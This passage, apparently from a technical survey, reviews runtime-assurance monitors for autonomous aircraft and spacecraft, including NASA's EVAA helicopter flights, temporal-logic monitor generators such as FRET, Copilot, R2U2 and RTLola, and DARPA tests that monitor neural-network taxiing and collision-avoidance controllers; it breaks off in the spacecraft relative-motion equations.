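NASA next used the software on two Sikorsky helicopters, an S-76B and an S-70 Black Hawk, in partnership with Sikorsky and DARPA. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports 23 missions and 71.7 flight hours. The helicopters stood in for future air taxis, and each carried a Sikorsky safety pilot.

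In these tests, EVAA served mainly as "middleware" that connected research programs to the helicopters' automated controls. It also flew both helicopters along conventional, preplanned routes so that they met at the right place and time. When flying crossing paths at about 100 knots, they closed at 240 feet per second. A 2.5-second timing error could therefore use up the entire horizontal separation planned for some encounters, a tenth of a nautical mile.

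The team completed 33 planned tests of ACAS-Xr, a collision avoidance program for rotorcraft. EVAA flew the avoidance manoeuvre automatically in some of them, and a human pilot flew it in others. The team also completed 34 of 51 planned tests of a program that suggested new routes. EVAA flew the new route only after the pilot had selected it.

The team tested the ground-collision monitor in two ways. In one test, the S-76B descended toward Long Island Sound at 90 knots and a seven-degree angle. The team set the monitor to keep the helicopter at least 1,500 feet above the water, so a late recovery would still leave plenty of height. In the other, the helicopter flew toward a virtual wall 3,000 feet tall. Baccheschi and colleagues describe these tests as a demonstration but do not report how much distance remained when the helicopter recovered.

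The team ran only one algorithm at a time, to prepare for later research. These flights therefore did not test the Moral Compass, although they account for most of the flight hours reported for EVAA.

#### EVAA as the untrusted controller

On the helicopters, EVAA was itself under runtime assurance, as the primary controller, with Sikorsky's control system and the pilots as monitor and backup. NASA had developed EVAA to Level D, a low software assurance level, while Sikorsky's system met Level A, the highest. If EVAA's commands reached a design limit, Sikorsky's system returned the helicopter to its own flight control software. The pilots could also disconnect EVAA.

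The protection was useful because EVAA made both helicopters oscillate. It adjusted their speed to meet exact arrival times in the wind, and a helicopter changes speed by pitching its nose up or down. The nose moved about five or six degrees each way, roughly once every five seconds. The team reduced the motion but did not eliminate it, and the pilots disconnected the automation in a few cases.

#### What the coupler can hide

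The helicopter flights do support the idea of using a coupler so that other software doesn't have to account for the aircraft type. The S-76B had conventional hydraulic controls, while the Black Hawk had fly-by-wire controls, which carry commands electronically. Developers only had to connect their research programs to EVAA, which handled the connection to each helicopter.

The software and the aircraft can also interpret a number passed through the coupler differently. In the first automatic approach, EVAA was supposed to level off 30 feet above the ground. It did not level off there because the software used the helicopter's altitude data incorrectly and calculated that the helicopter was higher than it was. The crew corrected the error during the approach, and the team later raised the target to 100 feet. The arbiter could not correct such an error if all the monitors shared it.

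### Traffic and terrain together in 2025

Skoog later led Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which worked with Shield AI on another system with several monitors. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, Shield AI's own account, describes three sets of flights:

- In June, a ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain.
- In August, Shield AI's Hivemind software steered a remote-control aircraft toward simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened.
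- In November, a Bearhawk 5 aircraft flew with both ground-collision and well-clear monitors.

One of the November tests placed the aircraft between terrain and traffic on its right, a situation close to the problem Skoog had described in 2021. The aircraft avoided both by turning left and using a third option, climbing.

Logan does not say whether the software or a pilot flew the manoeuvre, or how the system combined the two warnings. He calls Hivemind "AI-enabled" but does not say whether a learned controller chose the path toward the terrain in August. The flights therefore add little evidence about arbitration when a neural network is flying the aircraft, even though NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* lists protection against faults in machine-learning software among EVAA's original purposes.

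### Verifying the arbiter

Separate monitors are easier to verify one at a time, but engineers also have to check how they behave together. Eight monitors form 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more. Many of these combinations will never arise, but engineers need a reason to exclude them.

The Moral Compass can be very simple, because finding the largest number in a list takes only a few lines of code. It is still critical, because an error there could give control to the wrong monitor in every conflict. It also depends on scores that the monitors calculate separately. If one monitor's score for its consequences is ten times too high, it will get control in conflicts where another monitor should have it, even if it predicts its own hazard perfectly.

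Needless interventions are also more harmful in a system with several monitors, because a false ground warning could take control from a geofence monitor that is responding to a real breach. EVAA's ground-collision monitor was prone to needless interventions in the study that replayed recorded flights.

Skoog told Aviation Week that the latest version used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and forbidden airspace. Sharing code leaves engineers with less to verify, but a mistake in it could make several monitors fail at once.

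#### Who sets the ranking

Whoever has authority over the flight sets EVAA's weights. Skoog says the architecture does not dictate them and expects a regulator or similar body to supply the rules. Graham Warwick of Aviation Week suggests that a drone could follow one set of rules in open country and load another, with local noise and privacy rules, when it reaches a city.

Choosing the weights is partly a moral judgement. NASA's ranking puts people first, but it does not specify how much risk to a person should justify the certain loss of an aircraft. Under a strict ranking, even a one-in-a-million risk to a person would outweigh a certain crash that harmed nobody. If the arbiter multiplied weights by probabilities instead, someone would have to decide how much property damage equals a given risk of death.

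No-fly zones can also serve different purposes, such as keeping noise away from houses or keeping drones out of the path of airliners. A drone avoiding a radio mast could reasonably enter the first kind of zone, but entering the second might put hundreds of people at risk. If the rules of behaviour gave every geofence the same score, the Moral Compass could send the drone into the airliners' path to save it from the mast.

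## Monitors generated from temporal logic

Most safety limits are first written in English, and the programmer who turns them into code may misread them or make a coding mistake. Engineers can reduce both risks by writing the requirement in a precise notation and using a tool to generate the monitor from it. Teams at NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have flown such monitors on unmanned aircraft. None of the published accounts of these flights mentions a learned controller, though in one test the monitor checked a neural network used to find people on the ground.

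### A notation for order and time

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at one moment, such as "the aircraft is within 50 metres of the fence". Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments. These four are common:

| Operator | Meaning at time t |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at all later times |
| F[0,2] p | p is true at some time in the next 2 seconds |
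| H p | p is true now and was true at all earlier times |
| O[0,2] p | p was true at some time in the last 2 seconds |

Take the requirement "when the aircraft is within 50 m of the fence, a turn away shall be commanded within 2 seconds". Let *near* mean that the distance is 50 metres or less, and *turn* that the autopilot is commanding a turn away. The obvious translation is

G(near → F[0,2] turn)

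where the arrow means "if … then". But this formula demands too much. An aircraft that has turned and now flies parallel to the fence, 40 metres away, is still near it, so the formula requires another turn command at least every two seconds. The engineer probably wanted the clock to start once, when the aircraft comes within 50 metres. If *enter* is true only at that moment, the formula becomes

G(enter → F[0,2] turn)

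This version refers to the future, which a monitor in flight cannot observe. An equivalent check uses only the past:

O[2,2] enter → O[0,2] turn

The monitor checks at every time step whether the autopilot has commanded a turn in the last two seconds if the aircraft came within 50 metres exactly two seconds ago.

### A verdict on a short flight

Suppose the monitor runs every half second while the aircraft flies straight at the fence at 10 m/s:

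| Time | Distance | Turn commanded? | Time since entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 55 m | No | – | No violation |
| 1.0 s | 50 m | No | 0 s | No violation yet |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | No | 0.5 s | No violation yet |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | No | 1.0 s | No violation yet |
| 2.5 s | 35 m | No | 1.5 s | No violation yet |
| 3.0 s | 30 m | No | 2.0 s | Violation |

A turn command at 3.5 seconds would not change the verdict, but one at 2.5 seconds would have prevented the violation.

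The formula can also cause a false alarm. If the autopilot sends a single turn command at 0.5 seconds, just before the aircraft comes within 50 metres, the monitor will report a violation at 3.0 seconds even though the aircraft is already turning.

### FRET, Ogma and Copilot

NASA has a separate tool for each step from sentence to code. The first, FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), accepts requirements in a restricted form of English. Each sentence has up to six parts in a set order:

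| Part | Fence requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | In flight mode |
| Condition | when fence_distance <= 50 |
| Component | the aircraft |
| Shall | shall |
| Timing | within 2 seconds |
| Response | satisfy turn_away |

*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) explains that a condition takes effect when it becomes true, which matches the *enter* version of the formula. FRET shows the engineer this interpretation in words and as a diagram, then produces future-time and past-time formulas.

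The second tool, Ogma, translates the past-time formula into a program for the third tool, Copilot. Ogma also generates the code that connects the monitor to the aircraft's other software. According to *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024), mistakes in that code can cause a whole mission to fail.

Copilot treats each signal as a stream, with one value per time step, and generates a monitor in C. It rejects any program that depends on future values or needs an unlimited history. The generated code stores past values in ring buffers, fixed-length arrays in which each new value overwrites the oldest. For the fence requirement, a direct translation would store five samples of each signal if the signals are sampled twice per second, or 101 if they are sampled fifty times per second. Either way, the monitor's memory use does not grow during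 the flight.

At each time step, the flight software calls the monitor's step function, which updates the buffers and checks the formula. The code has no loops or recursion, so each step does a limited amount of work. If the function finds a violation, it calls a handler that the developer has to write (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022).

Dutle and colleagues planned to use the three tools to add monitors to ICAROUS. In their example, a drone had to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, and the monitor would alert the operator to a violation. The work was still in progress in 2020, and they reported no flights. Adding new monitors would require operators to reinstall ICAROUS, whereas they normally change only its settings between flights.

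#### Checking the generated code

A mistake in Copilot's compiler could put an error into every monitor it generates. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the C code from each compilation. It tries to prove that the C code and the Copilot program start in matching states, and that every step keeps them matched and triggers the same handlers. If the proof succeeds, the two behave identically for any sequence of inputs.

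The team built the tool in just under a year, and testing it exposed several errors in Copilot. In one, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero in the C code but 0 in the Copilot program. Other errors involved unsafe use of memory. Copilot's developers have fixed them all.

The proof still depends on other software being correct, such as the compiler that turns C into machine code. For floating-point arithmetic, CopilotVerifier by default checks only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order. It does not check how rounding affects the result, so a verified monitor could still contain the kind of rounding error that NASA found in PolyCARP's polygon test.

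#### From research flights to flight software

Copilot dates from 2008, and its developers flew early monitors on small Edge aircraft. Goodloe and colleagues acknowledge that, for those tests, the team never argued to flight safety officials that the monitors reduced a known hazard. Engineers found the tool clumsy, and researchers had to write a lot of custom code for each monitor.

Copilot's code had become messy after years of student work, and it could not handle the data structures that hold most of the values in flight software. The team therefore rewrote most of the code. They also agreed to look into whether Copilot could help protect drones from unsafe mode changes and loss of separation, as NASA engineers had asked. Such monitors would count as critical flight software, which NASA's safety officials have to approve.

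Scott and colleagues report that drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have since flown with verified monitors. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying them, the team provided the CopilotVerifier proof, along with randomised tests showing that the monitors did not crash and used limited time and memory. Scott and colleagues do not say how many flights, warnings or false alarms there were, so their report supports the claim that the monitors were safe to carry but gives little evidence of how useful they were.

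### R2U2: monitoring from a separate chip

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) also checks temporal logic formulas, but it can run either as ordinary software or on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier explain in *Runtime Analysis with R2U2* (2016) that the FPGA version adds no work to the flight software and requires no changes to it.

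*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes an installation of the R2U2 monitor on an FPGA that was already part of an unmanned aircraft. R2U2 read sensor values from the aircraft's data bus but never wrote to it. A monitor connected this way can't easily disturb the aircraft, but it would need another connection to trigger a recovery.

R2U2 also estimates the cause of a problem. If two altimeters disagree, a formula can detect the disagreement but can't identify which altimeter is faulty. R2U2 passes the formula's result to a Bayesian network, which combines it with the probability of each fault. If one altimeter fails ten times as often as the other, it is ten times as likely to be the faulty one when the disagreement is the only evidence. Further evidence can change that estimate.

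Schumann, Rozier and colleagues demonstrated this method on recorded flight data from NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft. The 2016 demonstration used a laboratory rig with a real processor. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that engineers have integrated both R2U2 and Copilot into aircraft. Tests on recorded data can show whether a monitor detects a fault, but not what would have happened if the aircraft had responded to the monitor's verdict.

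### RTLola on German unmanned aircraft

RTLola, like Copilot, is a stream-based language. An engineer defines input streams, calculates further streams from them, and adds triggers that send a message when a condition is true. For example, a few lines of RTLola can calculate the average altitude over the last minute, update it every second, and warn the operator if it exceeds 300 metres. Running averages and counts like this are awkward to write in temporal logic.

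Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues developed monitors for DLR's ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft (*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, 2020). Before a monitor runs, their tools calculate how much memory it needs, then translate the monitor into a circuit for an FPGA. Schirmer reports that DLR flew a geofence monitor on an FPGA, with constant memory use and a guaranteed execution time (*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2025).

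#### A waypoint flight and a neural network

In another DLR flight test, an onboard RTLola monitor checked whether a drone followed its planned route. The drone had to stay within 10 metres of the route and come within 5 metres of each of ten waypoints in turn. The monitor allowed 30 seconds per waypoint.

The drone stayed close enough to the route until the mission ended, but the monitor found that it reached one waypoint late and never came within 5 metres of the last one. Schirmer concludes that the monitor worked as intended. The drone ended its mission at the last waypoint and flew home, so its autopilot may have counted the waypoint as reached from more than 5 metres away. In that case, the monitor and the autopilot could both have followed their own rules.

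DLR also tested a monitor on a 15.5-kilogram hexacopter that flew a programmed route over mannequins near a landing site. A neural network searched the camera images for people and drew a box around each one it detected. A conventional program searched for objects in depth images from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. For each box, the RTLola monitor checked whether the lidar program had found an object there within the last 200 milliseconds. If not, the monitor marked the detection as false.

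Schirmer shows the monitor accepting two correct detections and rejecting a false one, but does not give its overall error rates. The monitor checks only the boxes that the network draws, so it can reduce false detections but cannot find a person the network has missed, which is the more dangerous error for a drone about to land.

#### Volocopter's cargo drone

The aircraft maker Volocopter worked with DLR and the developers of RTLola to use monitors throughout an aircraft's development. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that moved from recorded data to simulation, then to the aircraft's hardware and finally to flight. The connections to the monitor changed at every stage, so the team put them in a separate layer and kept the monitor itself unchanged.

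One monitor checked that the remote-control system switched to its second controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one, a requirement much like the fence example. Another identified the phase of flight from rotor speeds and other data. Because sensors reported at different times, it averaged its checks over one second before comparing them.

The flight tests used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms. Some of the monitors were not flown. In the final test, the monitor sent its results to the ground station, where the remote pilot could see them, but it could not start a recovery. Baumeister and colleagues do not report any faults caught or false alarms in that flight.

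#### The cost of checking

The DLR and Volocopter accounts do not give processor loads from the flights, but Schirmer measured one way to save time on an ordinary computer. The monitor made a simple check at every step and ran a more complicated one only if the simple check failed. This reduced the time per step by up to 64% when every simple check passed, but added up to 34% when they all failed. The average time could therefore mislead a designer, because the monitor could be slowest when something was wrong.

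### Correct code for the wrong requirement

A tool can correctly translate a formula into a monitor even if the formula itself is wrong. Schirmer re-examined ten RTLola specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them with flight logs and simulations and considered them correct, but four contained errors.

One of them was supposed to warn of low fuel. It calculated the share of fuel that the aircraft had used, instead of the share that was left. For a tank that starts with 100 litres, the results would be:

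| Fuel left | Level calculated | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 litres | 0% | Below 50%, 25% and 10% |
| 80 litres | 20% | Below 50% and 25% |
| 40 litres | 60% | None |
| 5 litres | 95% | None |

Schirmer found the error by adding an assumption and an assertion to the specification. The assumption was that fuel only decreases in flight, and the assertion was that once the level drops below a threshold, it stays below. An automatic solver then found a sequence of fuel readings that satisfied the assumption but broke the assertion. This method works only if someone thinks of the right assertion. Proving that the generated code matched the specification would not have revealed the mistake, because the code did match it.

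The fence requirement has a similar flaw. At 10 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, an aircraft has a turn radius of about 18 metres, so it can still avoid the fence if it starts to turn when the two-second limit runs out, 30 metres away. At 20 m/s, the radius is about 71 metres. The aircraft will cross the fence even if it starts to turn as soon as it is within 50 metres, and the monitor will report no violation. If the autopilot waits the full two seconds, the aircraft will cross the fence at any speed above about 12 m/s.

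### After the verdict

The monitor in the fence example reports a violation only when the deadline has passed, so a designer who wants that verdict to start a recovery has to set the deadline early enough to leave time for one. The monitor can also predict the danger. The Volocopter team extended an earlier geofence monitor to estimate the time until the drone would cross the boundary.

These tools generate only the monitor, so engineers still have to provide the switch and the backup controller for recovery. According to the documentation for Space ROS, a version of the Robot Operating System for space missions, Ogma's users must decide how to address a violation. *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations* (2020), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a system that pairs monitors generated from temporal logic with recovery actions.

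DLR's simulations show why engineers have to test the monitor and the recovery together. In these simulations, an RTLola geofence monitor ended the flights of cargo aircraft. A gyrocopter cut its engine and descended on its freely turning rotor, with a 1,200-metre buffer to land in. In a 12.4 m/s wind, some runs ended outside the buffer, probably because the team had underestimated the wind's effect. Fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes had a 400-metre buffer and stayed inside it in every run.

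A monitor also needs correct data. FRET lets engineers choose any name for a signal, so someone has to match fence_distance to a value the aircraft supplies. If the navigation software supplies that distance in feet, the monitor will start its clock 50 feet (about 15 metres) from the fence. At 10 m/s, the aircraft will be about 5 metres past the fence when the monitor reports a violation. CopilotVerifier's proof would still be valid, because it covers how the monitor processes its inputs, not whether they are correct.

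Some bad data is deliberate, such as false aircraft positions that an attacker could broadcast over ADS-B. To catch these, the Volocopter team wrote a monitor that compares ADS-B reports with data from a second sensor. It can detect a false position only when the two differ.

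## Neural networks under runtime assurance in taxi and collision-avoidance tests

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program tested runtime assurance on real aircraft with neural networks in the primary controller. In the taxi tests, a network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images so that the aircraft could follow a runway's centreline. In the collision-avoidance tests, another network planned a route around an approaching aircraft. Boeing developed both networks. Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked together to develop ways of assuring learned components like these, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

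### From a camera image to a steering command

Boeing's taxi network, TaxiNet, uses a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. It uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To look for failures, a team from Berkeley varied the starting position and the clouds in the X-Plane flight simulator, then let the neural network, TaxiNet, steer for 30 seconds at a time. At first, Boeing did not tell the team which images it had used to train the network.

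A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. *SAVER* (2024), which uses TaxiNet as a test case for a verification method, gives this rule for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s:

steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

If the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the command is about −8.1 degrees, which steers it back. But if the network wrongly estimates both errors as zero, the command is also zero, and the aircraft drifts farther away at about 0.87 m/s.

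A monitor that checks only the network's output will not detect a wrong estimate of zero, because zero is also the correct estimate when the aircraft is taxiing perfectly. TaxiNet made such mistakes in the simulations of *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), where it confused other runway markings with the centreline and the aircraft failed to stay on course.

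### Position monitors and a command to slow down

The Collins Aerospace design estimates the aircraft's position without using the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings to track the aircraft's distance from the centreline. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's position.
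- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings and fills in when the other two position monitors are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the images used to train the network.

A selector continually chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses that estimate to issue a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct.

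The contingency manager bases its decision on where the aircraft would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft may stray up to 5 metres from the centreline, is heading 10 degrees away from it and can brake at 1 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Sideways drift while stopping | Braking must begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 12.5 m | 2.2 m | 2.8 m from the centreline |
| 2.5 m/s | 3.1 m | 0.5 m | 4.5 m from the centreline |

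If the position estimate could be wrong by a metre, braking would have to begin a metre sooner in each case. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover while it continues to steer. This can help avoid a stop, which would block a runway that other aircraft need. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a goal alongside keeping the aircraft on the runway.

The confidence monitor only helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after SLOW or HALT, so an unfamiliar image alone does not stop the aircraft. This should prevent some false alarms, since the network may steer well under a type of cloud that was absent from its training data.

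### Badly trained networks and a covered camera

To test the monitors, the Collins team used badly trained networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at 12:00. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. He does not say whether these runs took place on an aircraft, but the exact times of day suggest a simulator.

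The program also tested its methods on a small aircraft on the ground. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) says the system detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the team obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

Stopping was a sensible response to a noisy image. In *SAVER*'s analysis, noise kept the network from reliably correcting a 5-metre offset. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft had less than a 90% chance of being within a metre of the centreline.

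Neither DARPA nor Cofer's presentation gives the number of taxi runs, interventions, false alarms or missed failures. Their accounts show that the system responded correctly to several kinds of fault, but not how often it would do so.

### Another source of truth

GPS can be accurate enough to supervise the network but not to steer the aircraft in its place. Steering within 1.5 metres of a line takes more accuracy than detecting that the aircraft is about to leave a wide runway.

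The position monitors also have different weaknesses. An error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity adds up to 3 metres after a minute, so the computer vision monitor has to correct it. The computer vision monitor uses different software from the network but appears to use the same camera, so glare could disable both. Glare doesn't affect inertial sensors, but their errors grow much faster.

The selector can also choose the wrong source. If GPS is wrong by 5 metres but reports an expected error of 1 metre, the selector will prefer it to a vision estimate with an expected error of 2 metres. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) analyses the limits of identifying faults from comparisons like these. A third source can show which of two conflicting sources is wrong, but if two of the three fail in the same way, the correct one will appear to be at fault.

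#### Tests of the image and the network

Without a second position source, the monitor has to look for signs that the network's estimate is unreliable. Each check can miss some errors:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the training images | New lighting, bad weather or a covered lens | A wrong estimate from a familiar-looking image |
| Agreement among several networks | Images on which their estimates differ | A mistake they all learned from the same data |
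| Agreement among features in one image | One feature in the wrong place | An error that shifts every feature consistently |

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) bases runtime assurance on agreement among features. The network estimates each feature's position and the uncertainty of that estimate. A consistency check adapted from GPS receivers then tests whether the features fit together.

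A neural network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image produces eight coordinates. An aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over for checking. If the network misplaces one corner, the four will probably not fit any possible view of the runway. But if it identifies the corners of a parallel taxiway instead, they may fit together well.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) restricts the aircraft's actions instead of judging whether a single position estimate is right. Its simulated taxi test divides the possible positions into five ranges of cross-track error and three of heading error. For each image, the method produces a set of positions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and it allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the aircraft could be near either edge of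 the taxiway, the method would forbid a sharp turn in either direction. The probability is valid only if the images resemble those used to calibrate the method.

Waiting for several bad estimates before acting reduces false alarms, but less than it would if errors were independent. Consecutive images look almost identical, so a shadow that causes one error will probably cause the next. A network that misread 5% of images at random would misread three in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts.

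How serious an error is also depends on where the aircraft is. A one-metre error may be harmless near the centreline but could be dangerous near the edge. The 2024 reachability study therefore trained its failure detector on images that would lead the aircraft into a failure, rather than on all images with large errors. The detector correctly flagged one view by day but accepted the same view at night, when the centreline lights helped TaxiNet locate the aircraft.

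#### When the aircraft has to act without the camera

Detecting a perception failure is useful only if the aircraft can still reach safety. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) describes a method for staying safe after something else has detected the failure. DARPA, however, credits an "eyes-closed" safety kernel with both detecting anomalous inputs and choosing a response.

The method restricts the vehicle to states from which it could remain safe even if it permanently lost its observations. The guarantee requires immediate detection, which the paper calls very challenging in practice.

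### A network that plans a way around traffic

Boeing's collision-avoidance network received the other aircraft's position and velocity as numbers, which ruled out errors in interpreting images. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a small network with eight inputs: the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and direction to the other aircraft and to the goal.

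The network trained on about a million encounters in a two-dimensional simulator, equivalent to three years of flying. It received 100 points for avoiding the other aircraft and returning to its route, and lost 100 for coming within 1,000 metres of the other aircraft. If it kept its distance but missed the route, it lost 10 points.

Connecting the network's commands directly to the vehicle's controls caused oscillations, because the vehicle did not respond exactly as the training simulator did. The network made the problem worse, since its training did not guarantee smooth commands. The team therefore used the network to plan a route:

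1. The network selects an acceleration and a turn rate for the current situation.
2. A simple simulation moves both aircraft forward by one second.
3. The computer repeats these steps to produce a route with waypoints 20 seconds apart.
4. The autopilot flies the route and corrects small errors in position and timing.

The complete plan has 20 waypoints covering 400 seconds, and the computer produces it in less than 60 milliseconds. The simulation assumes a maximum turn rate of 3 degrees per second, which leaves some margin because the real Cessna 208 can manage 5. At 60 m/s, these rates give turn radii of about 1,150 and 690 metres, respectively.

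In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close to each other. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a separate safety monitor.

### Choosing between two plans

The monitor can check the network's plan before the aircraft starts to follow it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a design in which an alert based on ADS-B position data starts both the network and a backup planner. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path under each plan and the other aircraft's path, then assesses whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other. A selector then sends either the network's plan or the backup's to the autopilot.

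The intervention therefore switches entire routes, whereas most monitors discussed so far react only as the aircraft approaches a limit. Checking the whole route gives the backup more time, but the check has to cover the path between points, as PolyCARP's geofence check does. If two aircraft fly head-on at 60 m/s each, their planned positions could be 1,200 metres apart at one waypoint and again at the next, 20 seconds later, even though the aircraft would collide in between.

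A long plan also depends on what the other aircraft does. If that aircraft flies at 60 m/s and turns at 3 degrees per second for 30 seconds, it ends up about 1,300 metres from its predicted straight-line position. Cofer lists replanning as a way to extend the period the monitor can assess. Osipychev and colleagues describe another check, which compares the aircraft's progress with the plan and requests a new plan or switches to a backup if the error grows too large.

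Cofer also reports an analysis of the network itself with Marabou, a tool that checks properties of neural networks. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

If that minimum was the 1,000 metres used in training, two aircraft closing at 120 m/s would be about eight seconds from a collision. A turn at 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 100 metres sideways in that time. That could prevent the collision, but the aircraft would still pass far closer than 1,000 metres. To preserve the minimum, the monitor would have to reject the network's plan much earlier.

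### Why engineers introduce faults on purpose

Boeing demonstrated the learned collision-avoidance system on a Cessna 208 at Grant County International Airport in Washington state in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues leave the flight data to a separate paper. Cofer's presentation shows a second aircraft acting as the intruder and lists several scenarios, including different encounter angles, a moving area of bad weather and an intentionally defective network, but does not specify which of these the team flew or how often the monitor selected the backup plan.

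Because the defective network always produces bad plans, every encounter tests the monitor. A network that succeeds in 98% of encounters has a 67% chance of succeeding in 20 out of 20. The monitor would then have no failures to detect, and a perfect safety record would be no evidence that it worked.

Deliberately introduced faults test only the failures that engineers think of. A network trained on morning images may steer badly in the afternoon, but the change in light does not affect GPS. A harder test would make GPS drift at the same time, or send both planners and the monitor the same wrong position for the other aircraft. The published descriptions of the taxi and collision-avoidance tests mention neither. Engineers also need runs with a good network to check for false alarms, which they cannot do by counting interventions against a defective one.

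### Later tests and certification

Boeing has continued to test learned taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that a Cessna Caravan demonstrated an automated taxi system at NASA's Ames Research Center, as part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to develop requirements for safety-related AI. EASA (2025) included the project, called BEACON, on the agenda of a conference in August 2025.

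*Demonstrating ViSafe* describes a collision-avoidance system that combines learned perception with a safety filter. A neural network detects other aircraft with several cameras, and the filter uses control barrier functions to enforce separation. The team tested the system in simulation and in real flights, and reports that it consistently kept aircraft apart. The filter depends on the network, so it cannot respond to an aircraft that the network misses.

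Taxi networks may need runtime assurance for longer than collision-avoidance networks. In his 2023 presentation, Cofer argued that engineers could begin to certify simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, possibly even for the most critical functions, but that complex networks could not yet meet the requirements. Boeing's collision-avoidance network has eight inputs, while a colour image of 240 by 320 pixels, the size used in the 2025 shielding study, contains 230,400 values.

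## Learned controllers for spacecraft inspection and docking

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has trained neural networks to steer a spacecraft as it inspects a satellite or docks with it, and used runtime assurance to check the networks' thrust commands. Some of these networks have only six inputs, even fewer than Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The inputs are the position and velocity of one satellite relative to another. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this work. It was preparation for a hypothetical mission, and the team tested it in simulations and laboratories on the ground.

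### Why close approach suits the method

Two satellites in nearly the same orbit travel at several kilometres per second, but one can approach the other at less than a metre per second. Their motion depends almost entirely on gravity and thrust, so a simple model predicts it well over short periods. A monitor may therefore have minutes to act, compared with perhaps a second or two on a fighter.

The monitor needs that time because the thrusters are weak. The Air Force studies model a 12-kilogram satellite whose thrusters push with up to 1 newton along each axis, enough to accelerate it at about 0.083 m/s². At 3 m/s, it would need 36 seconds and 54 metres to stop.

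A collision can destroy both satellites, and damaged satellites usually cannot be repaired. In 2005 NASA's DART, a conventional, pre-programmed spacecraft, suffered a series of faults and hit the satellite it was supposed to approach.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the safe mode on existing spacecraft as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. After a fault, the spacecraft charges using its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. Safe mode may not be enough near another satellite, because a spacecraft that stops thrusting continues to drift.

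### The equations of relative motion

The Air Force studies call the passive satellite the chief and the one that moves around it the deputy. They measure the deputy's position from the chief, with x pointing away from Earth, y in the chief's direction of travel and z at right angles to the orbit. If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy is close by, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations give the deputy's acceleration:

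ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

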